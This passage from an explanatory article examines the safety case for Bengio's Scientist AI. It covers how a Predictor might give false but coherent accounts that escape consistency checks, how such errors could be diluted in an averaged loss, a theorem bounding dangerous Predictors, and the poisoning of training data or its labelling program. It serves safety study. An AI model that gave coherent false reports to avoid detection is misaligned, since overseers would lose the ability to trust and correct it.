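The claim is right about the first row, where the explanation implies a 0.22 probability of a breach but the Predictor reports 0.01. It does not cover the second row, where the explanation fully supports the reported probability but the Predictor assigns far too high a probability to the claim that only the wording changes. More questions about the code could expose a contradiction, unless the false account is coherent on those questions too.

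Bengio and colleagues have two replies to this kind of case. The first is that J penalises distance from the posterior, so it penalises a report of 0.99 when the posterior is 0.2, whether or not the answers are coherent. This solves the problem in principle, but nobody can calculate the posterior for such a large system. The reply therefore depends on finding a practical loss that detects the error from the prior and the data.

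The penalty might also be very small. If J used the logarithmic score, answering 0.99 instead of 0.2 would raise the expected penalty on that question by about 3.2. But J is an average, so 100 such errors among a million equally weighted questions would raise it by only about 0.0003. Giving more weight to questions about harm would help, but the errors could still be a small fraction of those questions.

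The second reply is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that training gives the Predictor no incentive to make them. The main safety theorem states that

probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors at any level of loss before training, and C is an upper bound on how much training can increase that fraction. In one illustration, a chatbot can seriously harm 100 users only if the Predictor wrongly approves 100 messages to each of them. If each error had an independent probability of 0.01, the probability of all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

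The theorem does not assume independence, which matters for false but coherent accounts. If a single misunderstanding of "harm" caused all 10,000 errors, and one Predictor in 1,000 had that misunderstanding, the fraction would be 0.001. The researchers argue that misunderstandings aligned with a harmful outcome should be rare and that training should not favour them. However, they have not shown that R is small for any specific threat, and they say that neither R nor C can be computed directly in practice.

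### Criticism and tests so far

Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the 80,000 Hours podcast in April 2026, reports two general criticisms of the design, that it may be less sound in practice than on paper and that it may arrive too late to matter. Wiblin also doubted Bengio's suggestion that Scientist AI could be more capable than current systems, because if it could, AI companies would have a strong reason to invest in it. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics and that competition keeps the companies focused on small changes to their existing methods.

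After Bengio's 2025 talk, an audience member worried that attackers could plant false statements in the training data. Bengio answered that the system would record doubtful statements as claims, not as facts. This protects against ordinary false web pages, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might corrupt the program that labels statements as claims or facts. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger safety system that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

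The published case is theoretical. Bengio and colleagues specify what the marking program must do but do not give a finished algorithm, and they report no experiments with a trained Predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the work in July, calls it a formal case based on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee, and says the team proposes experiments to test those assumptions. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the system as under development, with tests of each component planned at increasing scale. They also say that accurately predicting the effects of publishing different answers is still an open problem.

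According to Wiblin, LawZero has raised about $35 million, while a system as large as today's leading models would cost billions. The design calls for training the Predictor from scratch, because a language model trained on ordinary text has already learned to imitate people. Bengio and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning such a model on data that labels facts and claims could still help show whether the approach improves safety and reasoning.
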